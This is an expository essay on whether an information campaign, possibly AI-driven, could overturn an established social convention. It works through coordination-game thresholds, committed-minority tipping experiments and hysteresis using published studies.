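# Can an information campaign overturn an established convention?

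## Conventions, expectations and the argument that they are hard to overturn

A convention is a regular way of acting that each person follows because they expect others to follow it. A different way would also have worked if everyone had followed that instead. Keeping to one side of the road is the usual example. Accepting banknotes is another. A shopkeeper takes them because she expects her suppliers to take them from her. Philosophers and economists study conventions because languages, currencies and, on some accounts, governments depend on them. If a convention rests on what people expect of one another, someone who could change those expectations could change the convention.

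Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. In a referendum in October 1955, 82.9 per cent of voters had wanted to stay on the left and 15.5 per cent had wanted to move to the right, but parliament approved the change in 1963. Whichever side drivers preferred, knowing that everyone else would be on the right was enough reason to switch. A well-established convention can therefore be overturned in a day, though the Swedish state had a law and a fixed date. Whether a campaign can overturn one with information alone is disputed.

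### Why a convention holds

Game theorists model the driver's problem as a coordination game, in which each person does best by matching what the others do. Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they meet head-on. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
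| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left-left and right-right are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Both give the same payoffs, so A has to go by her estimate of what B will do. If she thinks B will keep right with probability *p*, her expected payoff is *p* from keeping right and 1 − *p* from keeping left, so she should keep right when *p* is above one half.

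Now suppose both drivers prefer the right, so that the right-right cell is worth 2 to each. Swedes had some reason for this preference, since more than nine in ten of them drove cars with the steering wheel on the left. Keeping right is now worth 2*p*, and A should do it once *p* passes one third. Her preference lowers the threshold, but if she is sure that B will keep left, she still keeps left, however much she prefers the right.

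The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on games of this kind in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he set five conditions for a regularity in a group's behaviour to count:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
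4. everyone prefers that all conform, so long as at least all but one do;
5. there is some rival regularity, incompatible with the existing one, about which everyone would feel the same if it prevailed.

The last condition makes a convention arbitrary. The fourth is stronger than equilibrium requires, because A wants to keep right given that B does and also wants B to keep right. The group must also have common knowledge (explained below) of all these conditions. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

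He also expected conventions to become norms, because people tend to reproach or distrust someone they see deviate. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that a group could in theory keep a convention without ever enforcing it. Where people do disapprove of deviation, switching first is harder, because the early switcher is unpopular as well as out of step. Tyler Burge raised a different difficulty. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language, and he held that their language is still a convention. Such people would have to learn that an alternative exists before anyone could shift their expectations towards it.

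### Obedience as a convention

The case for treating governments in the same way goes back to the eighteenth century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked why the many obey the few when the many have the greater force. He answered that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion", and that this is true even of despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his soldiers by their opinion. A tyrant's bodily strength reaches only a little way, so the rest of his power must come from our own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others". A soldier who despises the tyrant will still obey if he presumes that the other soldiers will.

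Hume, however, thought government depends on more than expectations about others. In his view, it was founded on the opinions that government is useful, that the rulers have a right to rule and that owners have a right to their property. He thought that a government's age alone leads people to believe it has a right to rule. A rumour about other people's intentions does not remove the support a ruler gets from being thought rightful.

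Obedience does not fit Lewis's definition neatly either. Suppose two citizens both want to be rid of a regime. Staying at home is worth 1 to each whatever the other does; protesting is worth 2 if the other joins in and 0 if not. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Seumas Miller has pointed out that hunting hare fails Lewis's test, because the hare hunter does not care whether the other hunts hare too. Likewise, the citizen at home does not need the other to stay at home. But she stays there because she expects the other to, and both would have been better off if both had protested, so the looser definition of convention covers her.

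In this game the citizen should protest if she thinks the other citizen is more likely than not to protest. She has to be much surer when protesting alone is more dangerous. If the payoff from protesting alone is −9 instead of 0, she has to be more than 90 per cent sure.

### What people want, what they expect, and what they think others expect

Most Swedish voters in 1955 wanted to keep driving on the left. That preference was separate from what they expected other drivers to do and what they thought other drivers expected of them. In a coordination game, these two expectations affect each other. I keep right if I expect you to, but you will keep right only if you expect me to, so I have to consider what you expect, and you have to consider what I think you expect.

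The chain ends if the plan is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact but may believe that nobody else does. If every student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late, the fact is mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge when one of them says it aloud to the class.

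An old puzzle illustrates the difference. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner has sauce on her face and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second, because each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped at the first ring. Both already knew what the cook told them, but after he spoke each also knew that the other knew it, which let her work out that her own face was messy.

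Scholars disagree about how much of this reasoning real conventions need. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject Lewis's common-knowledge condition. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli 2017), a review of models and experiments, describes a simple game in which people meet in pairs and try out names for an object. If the hearer already remembers the name the speaker uses, both drop every other name; if not, the hearer adds it. The whole population ends up with one name, although nobody has reasoned about what the population expects. Where a convention rests on this sort of habit, a message about other people's plans may have less effect than Lewis's account suggests.

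### Changing expectations without changing minds

An engineered shift in expectations is a deliberate attempt to change behaviour by changing what people think others will do. Ordinary persuasion tries to change what people want or what they believe about the thing itself, such as that a government is corrupt or a currency is unsound. People can change their minds about the government or the currency without changing what they expect others to do, and the reverse is also possible.

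If a rumour spreads that a town's shops will refuse a certain banknote from Monday, a shopkeeper who knows that the rumour is false and the note is good may still refuse it. She thinks her customers and suppliers have heard the rumour and will act on it, and she does not want to be left holding the note. If enough shopkeepers reason this way, the rumour comes true even though they never believed it. But each of them has to think that others have heard the rumour, that they will act on it, and that they will not simply look around on Monday morning and see neighbouring shops taking the note as usual.

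Persuasion can also change people's minds without changing what they do. Marshall (2025), reviewing a book on common knowledge by the psychologist Steven Pinker, describes Pinker's example of a population under an authoritarian government. If enough people protest, the regime will fall, but those who protest alone may be massacred. Each person may know that the government is awful but stay at home because they don't know whether others know it too. Convincing one more person in private therefore doesn't increase the number who would march.

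This makes the evidence hard to interpret, because researchers who measure changes in belief can miss changes in behaviour that required no change in belief. They can also find changes in belief that never affect behaviour. Baronchelli's list of central influences on a group includes broadcasting and what he calls informational feedback, which means telling people how popular each option is across the whole population. Informational feedback is the purer case of an engineered shift, and few studies of political advertising test it.

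### The optimistic argument

The optimistic argument concludes that no single source of information, AI included, can overturn a well-established convention by changing what people expect of one another. It rests on four claims:

1. Many people must switch at once, because anyone who switches alone loses by it.
2. Campaigns move few people.
3. People check what they hear against their own sources and the people around them.
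4. A push that falls short comes undone, because those who switched find themselves out of step and go back.

The claims depend on each other more than the list suggests. Suppose that 40 per cent of a population must switch before the rest gain by following (the tipping threshold), and that a campaign moves 2 per cent. The campaign fails. If the 2 per cent then drift back, each later campaign starts from nothing. If they stay where they are, twenty such campaigns would reach the threshold. So weak campaigns are reassuring only if the old convention recovers between them and the threshold is well above what one campaign can move.

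The ideas that people need to switch together and that there is a recovery afterwards come more from game theory than from any writer on AI. Baronchelli writes that conventions last because a person who deviates alone makes everyone worse off, and that self-enforcing ones, such as which side of the road to drive on, persist indefinitely once established. He also covers mechanisms that alter a consensus after it has formed. The economist Robert Sugden defines conventions partly by their ability to resist invasion by deviants. Hume made an early version of the argument in *Of the Origin of Government*, where he wrote that a magistrate whose power rests on opinion "can never subvert other opinions" as deeply rooted as his own title to rule. Hume's example was the sultan, who could take any man's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax.

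In *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of generative AI's role in the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay argue that campaigns move few people. They contrast the more than $15 billion spent on that year's American election cycle with a series of large studies that found small effects or none. They limit the argument to broadly democratic systems. *Misinformation reloaded*, an earlier commentary by Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), is similarly limited because most of its evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Neither argument covers a town with only one radio station.

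The claim that people check what they hear comes mainly from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the mental checks people apply to messages and their sources, usually known as epistemic vigilance. He thinks people are more often too stubborn than too gullible, especially when they cannot argue back. He said that with colleagues, friends and family, they mostly change their minds when they should.

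The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a long causal chain connects AI systems' capabilities to their effects on society, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, where better engineering cannot remove them. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The blogger oliviahelens calls this prediction baseless in *AI is Not Normal Technology* and says that evidence on AI persuasion already contradicts it.

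Even if campaigns can rarely persuade people to act "against their own self-interest", they might still overturn a convention. In a coordination game, switching is in a person's interest once she expects the others to switch. The shopkeeper who refuses the banknote because she expects others to refuse it loses nothing by doing so. The same objection applies to Simon and Altay, who write that mass persuasion mostly fails when it runs against people's incentives, preferences or values. With a convention, people's incentives depend largely on what they expect others to do. Simon and Altay also describe cases in which nearly everyone changed their beliefs at once, such as when Queen Elizabeth II died, and they explain these by trust in sources that agreed with one another.

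None of these writers puts the four claims together as an argument about conventions. Simon and Altay are concerned with elections, Mercier with belief, Narayanan and Kapoor with the effects of a technology, and Baronchelli with how agreement forms in the first place. Each part may be sound in its own field and still fail to carry over to a currency or a regime. Someone with a particular case to judge therefore has to put these questions to it:

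1. What share of people must switch before the rest gain by following?
2. If the convention gives way under pressure, does it return when the pressure ends?
3. What share of people can a media campaign reach and change?
4. What reasons do the people who receive the claim have to believe it, or to doubt its source?
5. Whom can they ask, and which rival sources reach them?
6. Could a single public signal, which everyone receives and knows that others receive, make the slow work of persuasion unnecessary?
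7. If the campaign uses AI systems that talk with people, how far does conversation change what they think and what they do?
8. Is AI still one source among many for these people, or do their other sources and contacts now rely on it as well?

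## How many people must switch before the rest follow

The first claim of the optimistic argument is that many people must switch at once. The calculation that gave the driver her thresholds of one half and one third also works for a whole population, and it partly determines how many people must switch.

### When switching pays

Suppose that two people who meet each get *a* if both use the old convention and *b* if both use the new one, and that a mismatch pays nothing. A shopkeeper expects a share *p* of the people she deals with to use the new convention. She can expect *pb* from each encounter if she switches and (1 − *p*)*a* if she doesn't. Switching pays when *pb* is more than (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to

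*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold. Easley and Kleinberg (2010) derive the same rule in their textbook chapter *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, but they use *a* for the new behaviour and *b* for the old.

Often a mismatch does pay something, or costs something. Let *c* be what a person gets from using the new convention with someone who uses the old, and *d* what she gets from using the old with someone who uses the new. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give a general threshold that in these letters is

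(*a* − *c*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)).

Here *a* − *c* is the loss from switching too early and *b* − *d* is the loss from switching too late. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Case | Share at which switching pays |
|---|---|
| Old and new equally good | 50% |
| New 1.5 times as good | 40% |
| New twice as good | 33% |
| Equally good, with a fine of half the value of a match for using the new | 75% |
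| Equally good, with the same fine for using the old | 25% |
| The protester from the last section, who gets −9 if she protests alone | 91% |

A fine larger than the value of a match removes the threshold. Switching is worthwhile even for the first person if the fine is on the old convention, and never worthwhile, however many others switch, if it is on the new one.

People respond to the share of their own contacts who have switched, which may differ from the share in the country. Easley and Kleinberg describe a network of 17 people in which each person switches once 40 per cent of their contacts have. Two people adopt the new behaviour and five more follow over three steps, but the spread stops at the edge of a close-knit group. At that threshold, a group whose members all have more than 60 per cent of their contacts inside it will not respond to anything that happens outside. If the new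 behaviour were improved enough to lower the threshold to 33 per cent, it would spread through the whole network. The spread can also restart if one more person switches, but only if that person is well placed. Switching either of two people just across the boundary would have no further effect.

Conventions can therefore differ between neighbours for a long time. Ye and Zino mention that Dutch Protestants wear the wedding ring on the right hand and Dutch Catholics on the left. For the same reason, a campaign that wins over 10 per cent of a country may change nothing if those people are scattered, but may overturn the convention in one town if they all live there.

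### How a committed minority can do it with fewer

The formula assumes that people know what share of the population has switched, but mostly they have to judge it from the people they have met. This gives a committed minority, who use the new convention whatever others do, a chance to overturn the old one. The first claim of the optimistic argument does not apply to them, because they accept the losses.

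Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, modelled people who remember the names they heard in their last 12 encounters and use whichever name came up most. Suppose that a share *C* of the group always uses a new name and everyone else starts with the old one. The chance that at least 7 of 12 remembered partners used the new name is the sum, for *k* from 7 to 12, of

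(12 choose *k*) × *C*^*k* × (1 − *C*)^(12 − *k*).

This is about 0.07 per cent when *C* is 15 per cent and about 1.4 per cent when *C* is 25 per cent, roughly twenty times as much.

A chance of 1.4 per cent looks small, but each person who switches raises it for everyone else. Mathematicians at the University of British Columbia have put this feedback into one equation. In Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, the share *r* of encounters in which people hear the new name settles where

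*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*) × Φ(*r*),

and Φ(*r*) is the chance that an ordinary person's memory favours the new name, with a tie counting as half. At 25 per cent committed, Φ starts at 3.4 per cent once ties are in. The new name's share of encounters therefore rises to 27.6 per cent. At that share Φ is 5.4 per cent, which lifts the new name to 29.0 per cent, then to 30.1, and so on. The climb is slowest at a little over 30 per cent and then speeds up until everyone has switched. At 15 per cent committed, the same steps come to rest just above 15 per cent.

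The tipping point for a memory of 12 is about 24.2 per cent, which is also what Centola and colleagues found in simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 people. Each person in the model still has a 50 per cent threshold, so they switch only when most of their remembered partners have used the new name. But a few people reach that threshold early because they happen to meet an unusually high share of people using the new name.

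The size of the minority needed also depends on how good the two conventions are. In the simulations, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent was enough when the new convention was worth twice as much as the old. When the old one was worth twice as much as the new, a minority could still win, but it would need to be roughly 40 per cent, by Wyse and Foxall's equation.

### The naming experiment

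Centola and colleagues then tried this with people. They recruited 194 volunteers online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random, showed both partners a photograph of the same face and asked each to type a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partner had typed. They did not know how many people were in the group, whether they had met a partner before or how popular a name was overall. Every group soon settled on one name.

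At that point, confederates working for the researchers, whom the players could not tell apart from the others, all began to type a different name and kept to it until the end. The researchers chose names that had often won in earlier games, such as "Mary", so that the new name would be no worse than the established one. They ran five trials with two groups in each, one with a committed minority of less than a quarter and the other with a quarter or more. The minorities ranged from 15 to 35 per cent.

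When the minority made up less than a quarter of the group, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the final round, and players who tried it tended to go back to the old one. When the minority made up a quarter or more, most players adopted the new name every time. With minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of ordinary players adopted it, and with 31 per cent, all of them did. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that did not.

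The payoff formula gives this game a threshold of 50 per cent, so the experiment supports the idea that a committed minority of about half that size can overturn a convention. It is weaker evidence for the exact figure. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent, so the true tipping point for this game could be anywhere between them. Ten groups is also a small sample. If a minority of a quarter really succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, five successes out of five would still happen about one time in twenty. The evidence that the tipping point is sharp comes largely from the simulation, which predicted about 80 per cent of the players' individual choices. The researchers had estimated the simulation's memory length from play on the same website.

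Centola and colleagues wrote that 25 per cent is "not expected to be a universal value". They pointed out that their players had money at stake but no emotional attachment to the established name, and that such attachments can increase resistance in the real world.

Later experiments with people have used similar designs but have not replicated this one. *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* reports on 592 participants at a university in Madrid, who chose between colours in 21 sessions under four settings. Depending on the setting, 14 or 16 of the 21 sessions ended in full consensus on the minority's colour. In the rest, at least one person held out. The researchers counted anyone who tried the new colour once as a permanent adopter, which favours the innovation.

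Ye and Zino describe a 2021 experiment by Ye and others in which groups of 12 included two to four computer players, 17 to 33 per cent of the group. The computer players first helped to establish one option and then all changed to the other. Some groups followed quickly, some followed after a delay and some never did. Unlike Centola's players, these participants saw what share of the group had chosen each option in the previous round. They tended to stick with their own last choice and to favour whichever option was gaining support. A model without those two tendencies could not reproduce the range of outcomes. If people respond to growth in support as well as to its current level, a campaign that can make a small movement look like a growing one has an advantage that the payoff formula leaves out.

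### Why estimates run from under 1 per cent to 40 per cent

Other researchers have reached very different numbers. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) list several in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*. A study of changes in English and Spanish usage suggested that a committed minority of 0.3 per cent can be enough. A model of the naming game gave 10 per cent. Studies of women in corporate leadership proposed 30 per cent, and related work went up to nearly 40. Ye and Zino add 3.5 per cent from research on civil resistance. These figures do not all measure the same thing, and some come from models that make different assumptions about people.

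One assumption is the length of memory. The next table gives the committed minority needed when the two conventions are equally good, from Wyse and Foxall and from Centola and colleagues.

| Encounters remembered | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | any at all |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 40% |
| without limit | approaches 50% |

The row for three or four can be solved by hand, and the answer is exactly one ninth. People with short memories more often see a misleading run of partners, so a smaller minority can start the process. Judging a real case therefore requires knowing how much recent experience people go by. A shopkeeper who takes a hundred payments a day would not change her view of a currency because of seven odd ones, whereas someone who attends one political meeting a year has little to go by.

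Wyse and Foxall estimate that the minority that could overturn a convention in the real world lies between zero and 50 per cent. This range understates how many people the challengers may need, because it holds only where the two conventions are equally good. If the old convention is worth twice as much as the new one and memories are very long, the payoff formula determines the required share, which approaches 67 per cent.

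Reluctance to change can raise or lower the number of people who must switch. In Centola's simulations, a preference for the old convention raises it. Iacopini and colleagues modelled a different kind of reluctance, in a version of the naming game where people meet in groups as well as in pairs. A group that could agree on a name does so only with a certain probability. Otherwise its members keep the names they had and add the one they have just heard. The researchers ran the model on face-to-face contacts that wearable sensors had recorded among 327 people at a French high school. When groups settled on one name about a third of the time, a single committed person, 0.3 per cent of the school, converted everyone in a run typical of 95 per cent of their simulations. When groups always settled, a single committed person converted nobody permanently.

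This happens because people who are slow to drop a name keep both the old name and the new one. They sometimes pass on the new name, while committed people never pass on the old one. If people are too reluctant to drop a name, the new one doesn't take over and the two exist side by side. The committed minority did best when people met in pairs or in very large groups, and worst in groups of intermediate size.

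This mechanism works only if people can follow both conventions at once. A shop can accept two currencies and a speaker can know two words, but a driver cannot keep to both sides of the road. The 0.3 per cent figure is therefore no reason to expect that one determined person could change which side a country drives on.

The outcome also depends on how long the game lasts. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, any committed minority would win if the game went on for ever. Below the threshold, though, the old convention lasts for an extremely long time, and even above it the change may take longer than the period observed. In simulations with a population of 1,000, minorities of 25 to 30 per cent did not always overturn the convention within 45 rounds, the average length of the real games.

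*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents who move about a network by swapping places with neighbours, while ordinary agents otherwise stay put and copy the majority around them. In many of the set-ups, the whole population eventually switched, and the size of the committed minority mainly affected how long it took. The ordinary agents had no reason to prefer either convention and no contact with anyone who argued against the change, and the committed agents never tired. A real campaign has to pay its people or keep up their enthusiasm, so it matters whether it can do so for as long as the switch would take.

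*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, found an average tipping point close to 25 per cent, with most cases between 10 and 43 per cent. This average does not independently confirm Centola's similar figure, because the review counted everyone who had adopted by the moment when adoption was speeding up fastest, including people who had already followed the minority. The average comes from 59 cases in which a majority did switch, drawn from about a dozen papers. Only 36 per cent of the cases from experiments and observation tipped at or below 25 per cent. Some of the systems in the review never tipped, and several models gave very low thresholds that the empirical studies did not match.

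The number of people who must switch can depend on the convention, even when the method is the same. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that, in groups of AI language models, it took a larger minority to displace a name that the models tended to favour.

### Where people misapply the figure

The most common error is to apply the naming game's 25 per cent threshold, found when players stood to lose only 10 cents a round, to something with money, law or feeling behind it. *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, an online critique, quotes the environmental campaigner George Monbiot, who hoped to enlarge the circle of people committed to systemic change until it reached a threshold he put at roughly 25 per cent of the population. The figure is also sometimes misreported. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through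 Clustering*, which reports a later network experiment, gives the successful minority in the naming game as approximately 20 per cent of the group, but no minority of 21 per cent or less succeeded in that game.

For money and law, the payoffs need revising. A new currency may buy bread as well as the old one but be useless for paying taxes or a mortgage, which lowers *b* and raises the threshold. A penalty for refusing legal tender raises it further. Customs also differ in how strictly people enforce them. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), which models the spread of norms, concludes that in stricter societies a new norm may need to offer substantially greater benefits for people to adopt it.

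Feelings are harder to put into the formula, since some people will not switch however many others do. Everall and colleagues cite a survey by Janas and others that asked 4,086 Americans how many people would have to support affirmative action before they would too. Many respondents were at the extremes and would either support it or oppose it whatever others did. Only those in between can respond to a change in expectations. If half the population is immovable, a group large enough to make the other half switch still cannot make everyone switch.

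The other common error is to count people who agree as people who act. Each of Centola's confederates used the new name in every encounter. Suppose a survey finds that a quarter of a town wants to be rid of the old banknotes, but only one in five of these people refuses them. The committed minority is then 5 per cent, and the chance that most of a person's last 12 partners refused the notes is about one in two million, compared with 1.4 per cent if the whole quarter had refused them. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* attributes the gap between agreeing and acting to the drawbacks of going first. *Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) models opinions and actions separately, with 20 per cent of the population as committed innovators. The innovation spread, failed, or left people enforcing an unpopular norm, depending on how open the others were and how strongly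 the perceived group norm influenced them.

Applying these results to an information campaign also makes success look harder than it is. The committed minorities in these models and in the naming game had to win people over by example, one encounter at a time, because nobody could see what the whole group was doing. But the *p* in the payoff formula is the share that a person expects to meet. If the banknote rumour leads a shopkeeper to expect refusals from 60 per cent of her customers and suppliers, she is past a threshold of 50 per cent before anyone has refused a note.

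## Whether the convention returns once the pressure ends

Suppose the banknote rumour works. The shopkeeper expects 60 per cent of the people she deals with to refuse the old notes, so she refuses them too. A week later she learns that nobody had planned to refuse them. The fourth claim of the optimistic argument assumes that she now accepts them again. With the single threshold of the last section she would, unless most of the other shops had changed by then. But changing back is also a nuisance, and taking that into account gives two thresholds, one for changing and another for changing back.

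### One threshold for leaving, another for returning

Let *s* be the cost of changing convention, spread over the encounters a person expects to have afterwards. If a new till and price list cost a shop as much as 20 successful encounters are worth, and the shopkeeper thinks in terms of her next 100 customers, *s* is 0.2. With *a*, *b* and *p* as in the last section, switching pays when *pb* − *s* is more than (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to

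*p* > (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b*).

Someone who has already switched faces the cost in the other direction. She goes back only when (1 − *p*)*a* − *s* is more than *pb*, or

*p* < (*a* − *s*) / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *s* is 0.2, people leave the old convention when the new one's share rises above 60 per cent and return when it falls below 40 per cent. Between those shares, nobody has a reason to switch, whichever convention they use.

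| Value of the new convention (old = 1) | Cost of changing, *s* | People leave the old when the new passes | People return when the new drops below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 48% | 32% |

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Take two towns with identical shops, both using the old notes, and *s* at 0.2. One council fines shops 1.3 for every encounter in which they use the old notes. Even if no other shop has switched, a shop now loses 0.3 per encounter by staying and 0.2 by switching, so they all switch. A year later the council drops the fine. Each shop expects all the others to use the new notes, which is far above 40 per cent, so it keeps using them. The other town, which now has the same rules, still uses the old notes. If the fine had been 1.1, a shop would have lost 0.1 by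 staying and 0.2 by switching alone, so the fine would have had no lasting effect unless the shops had expected one another to switch.

The fourth claim is therefore true of only some failed campaigns. Suppose a rumour convinces some shops that most of the rest are about to change, and these shops switch. If they turn out to be 30 per cent of the town's shops, they go back. If they are 45 per cent, they keep the new convention, and the next campaign has to win over another 15 per cent instead of 60 per cent.

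Campaigns that move 2 per cent of people at a time do not build up in this way, because such small gains last only when *s* is so high that hardly anyone else would follow. A gain of 2 per cent survives only if *s* is at least 0.96, and at that value the rest would not switch until 98 per cent of people had.

Going back may also be easier than leaving, because a shop that has refused the old notes for a week still has its old price list. If returning lowers a person's payoff by 0.05 per encounter, people return once the new convention's share falls below 47.5 per cent. This is a reason to correct a false rumour quickly, before shops throw their old lists away.

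A new convention can also outlast its promoters when there is no penalty for switching. *Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) uses the naming-game equation from the last section to model public support for climate action. In the case worked through in that section, with a committed minority of 25 per cent and a memory of 12 encounters, the population returns to the old name if the minority gives up and behaves like everyone else before the new name's share reaches one half. A campaign that ran out of money at 45 per cent would therefore have no lasting effect. If the minority gives up after one half, the new name finishes spreading without help and does not retreat.

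### What random deviations do, and how long they take

So far we have assumed that a convention stays in place unless someone pushes it. People also make mistakes and try things out, and in 1993 economists working separately studied what happens if they never stop doing so. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), people drift towards whatever has been working better, but some change at random in every period. In a large population with two possible conventions, the one that prevails in the long run is the "risk-dominant" one, which is the convention a person should choose if she thinks others are equally likely to follow either. If people gain nothing from a mismatch, the risk-dominant convention is the better of the two. Peyton Young reached a similar result the same year for people who respond to incomplete information about what others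 have done.

In a group of 100 people, if a new convention is worth 1.5 times the old and there is no penalty for changing, the new one becomes worth using once 40 per cent of people use it. Suppose each person uses the wrong convention by mistake one day in ten. The group leaves the old convention on the first day that at least 40 people make this mistake. To go back, at least 60 people would have to make it on the same day, which is about ten billion billion times less likely. Over unlimited time, the group therefore follows the new convention almost always.

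The chance that 40 people err on the same day is about one in 340 trillion, so the group can expect to wait about 900 billion years for that to happen. A group of ten needs only four people to err on the same day, which happens about one day in 78.

Ellison (1993) concludes in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines which convention people follow in a large population where anyone may meet anyone. Where people deal with only a few neighbours, random deviations may determine the convention within a reasonable time, because they can take over a small group first and spread from there. In the simplest case, people stand in a line and deal only with the person on either side. If the threshold for switching is below one half, two neighbours who adopt the new convention convert the people next to them, who convert the next two, and so on.

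Morris (2000) shows in *Contagion* that on a square grid where each person has four neighbours, a small group can convert everyone only if the threshold is no more than 25 per cent. If diagonal neighbours count too, the limit is 37.5 per cent. No network has a limit above 50 per cent, because anyone who joins when more than half of her contacts have already joined removes more links between adopters and non-adopters than she adds, so eventually the links run out and the spread stops. With two equally good conventions and *s* at 0.2, the threshold is 60 per cent, so no small group can convert a large population by example on any network.

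Random mistakes help a new convention spread where the adoption threshold alone would stop it. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, describe a grid on which people adopt once two of their four neighbours have. A block of adopters fills out to a rectangle and stops. If one person just outside the rectangle adopts by mistake, her neighbours along that side follow and the block gains a row. Mistakes also shrink the block, but above a certain size it gains more than it loses. They showed that where contacts are mostly local, the obstacle to a change does not grow with the population. In well-mixed networks, the waiting time can grow exponentially with population size.

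A new practice can spread fast under the right conditions. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, simulated a practice worth twice the old one among people with four neighbours each. It reached 99 per cent of them before the average person had 25 chances to reconsider. A person whose neighbours all kept to the old practice would have taken about 54 chances to try the new one. For small improvements, the wait was many thousands of chances. Because a practice can spread and then reverse, Young counted a spread as successful only if it was very likely to last. *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* later concluded that a practice can spread fast whatever the shape of the network, provided the gain is large enough and people's choices are noisy enough.

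These results are not forecasts for a particular currency or regime. *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) points out that the convention that wins over infinite time need not be the first one a population reaches, and that a population may stay locked into another indefinitely. The long waits also depend on people making their mistakes independently. But a campaign tries to make 40 people in the hundred deviate on the same day, and the figure of 900 billion years is irrelevant to whether it can.

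### Groups that keep a norm after it has turned harmful

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020; journal version 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing in people whether a convention returns once the pressure ends. The researchers divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, most of them of 20 people. In each period, players were paired at random and each chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at the start, and every group settled on it. Then players' rewards changed, one player at a time in random order, so that green paid them more, until everyone would have been better off with green. The players knew that this was happening. When partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for a player whose colour was rarer in the group, so those who switched first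 paid the most.

In this game the tipping threshold is half of (1 − gain/penalty), where the gain is the extra reward for choosing the colour one now prefers and the penalty is the largest possible for a mismatch. A gain of 14 per cent of the penalty gives a threshold of 43 per cent, and a gain of 40 per cent gives 30. The economists' model also let players differ in how much they thought their own deviation would speed up the change. It predicted that groups would nearly always abandon blue if the threshold was below 35 per cent and rarely do so if it was above.

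| Condition | Threshold | Groups that left blue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline, with faster feedback on what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline, with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline, with a reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
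| Baseline, with information on what most people now preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline, with a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model matched the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows, or 96 per cent. Half of those groups left blue, so guessing the same outcome for all of them would have been right half the time. The economists had estimated the spread of players' beliefs from the same experiment, which makes a good fit easier, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and used it to predict the others.

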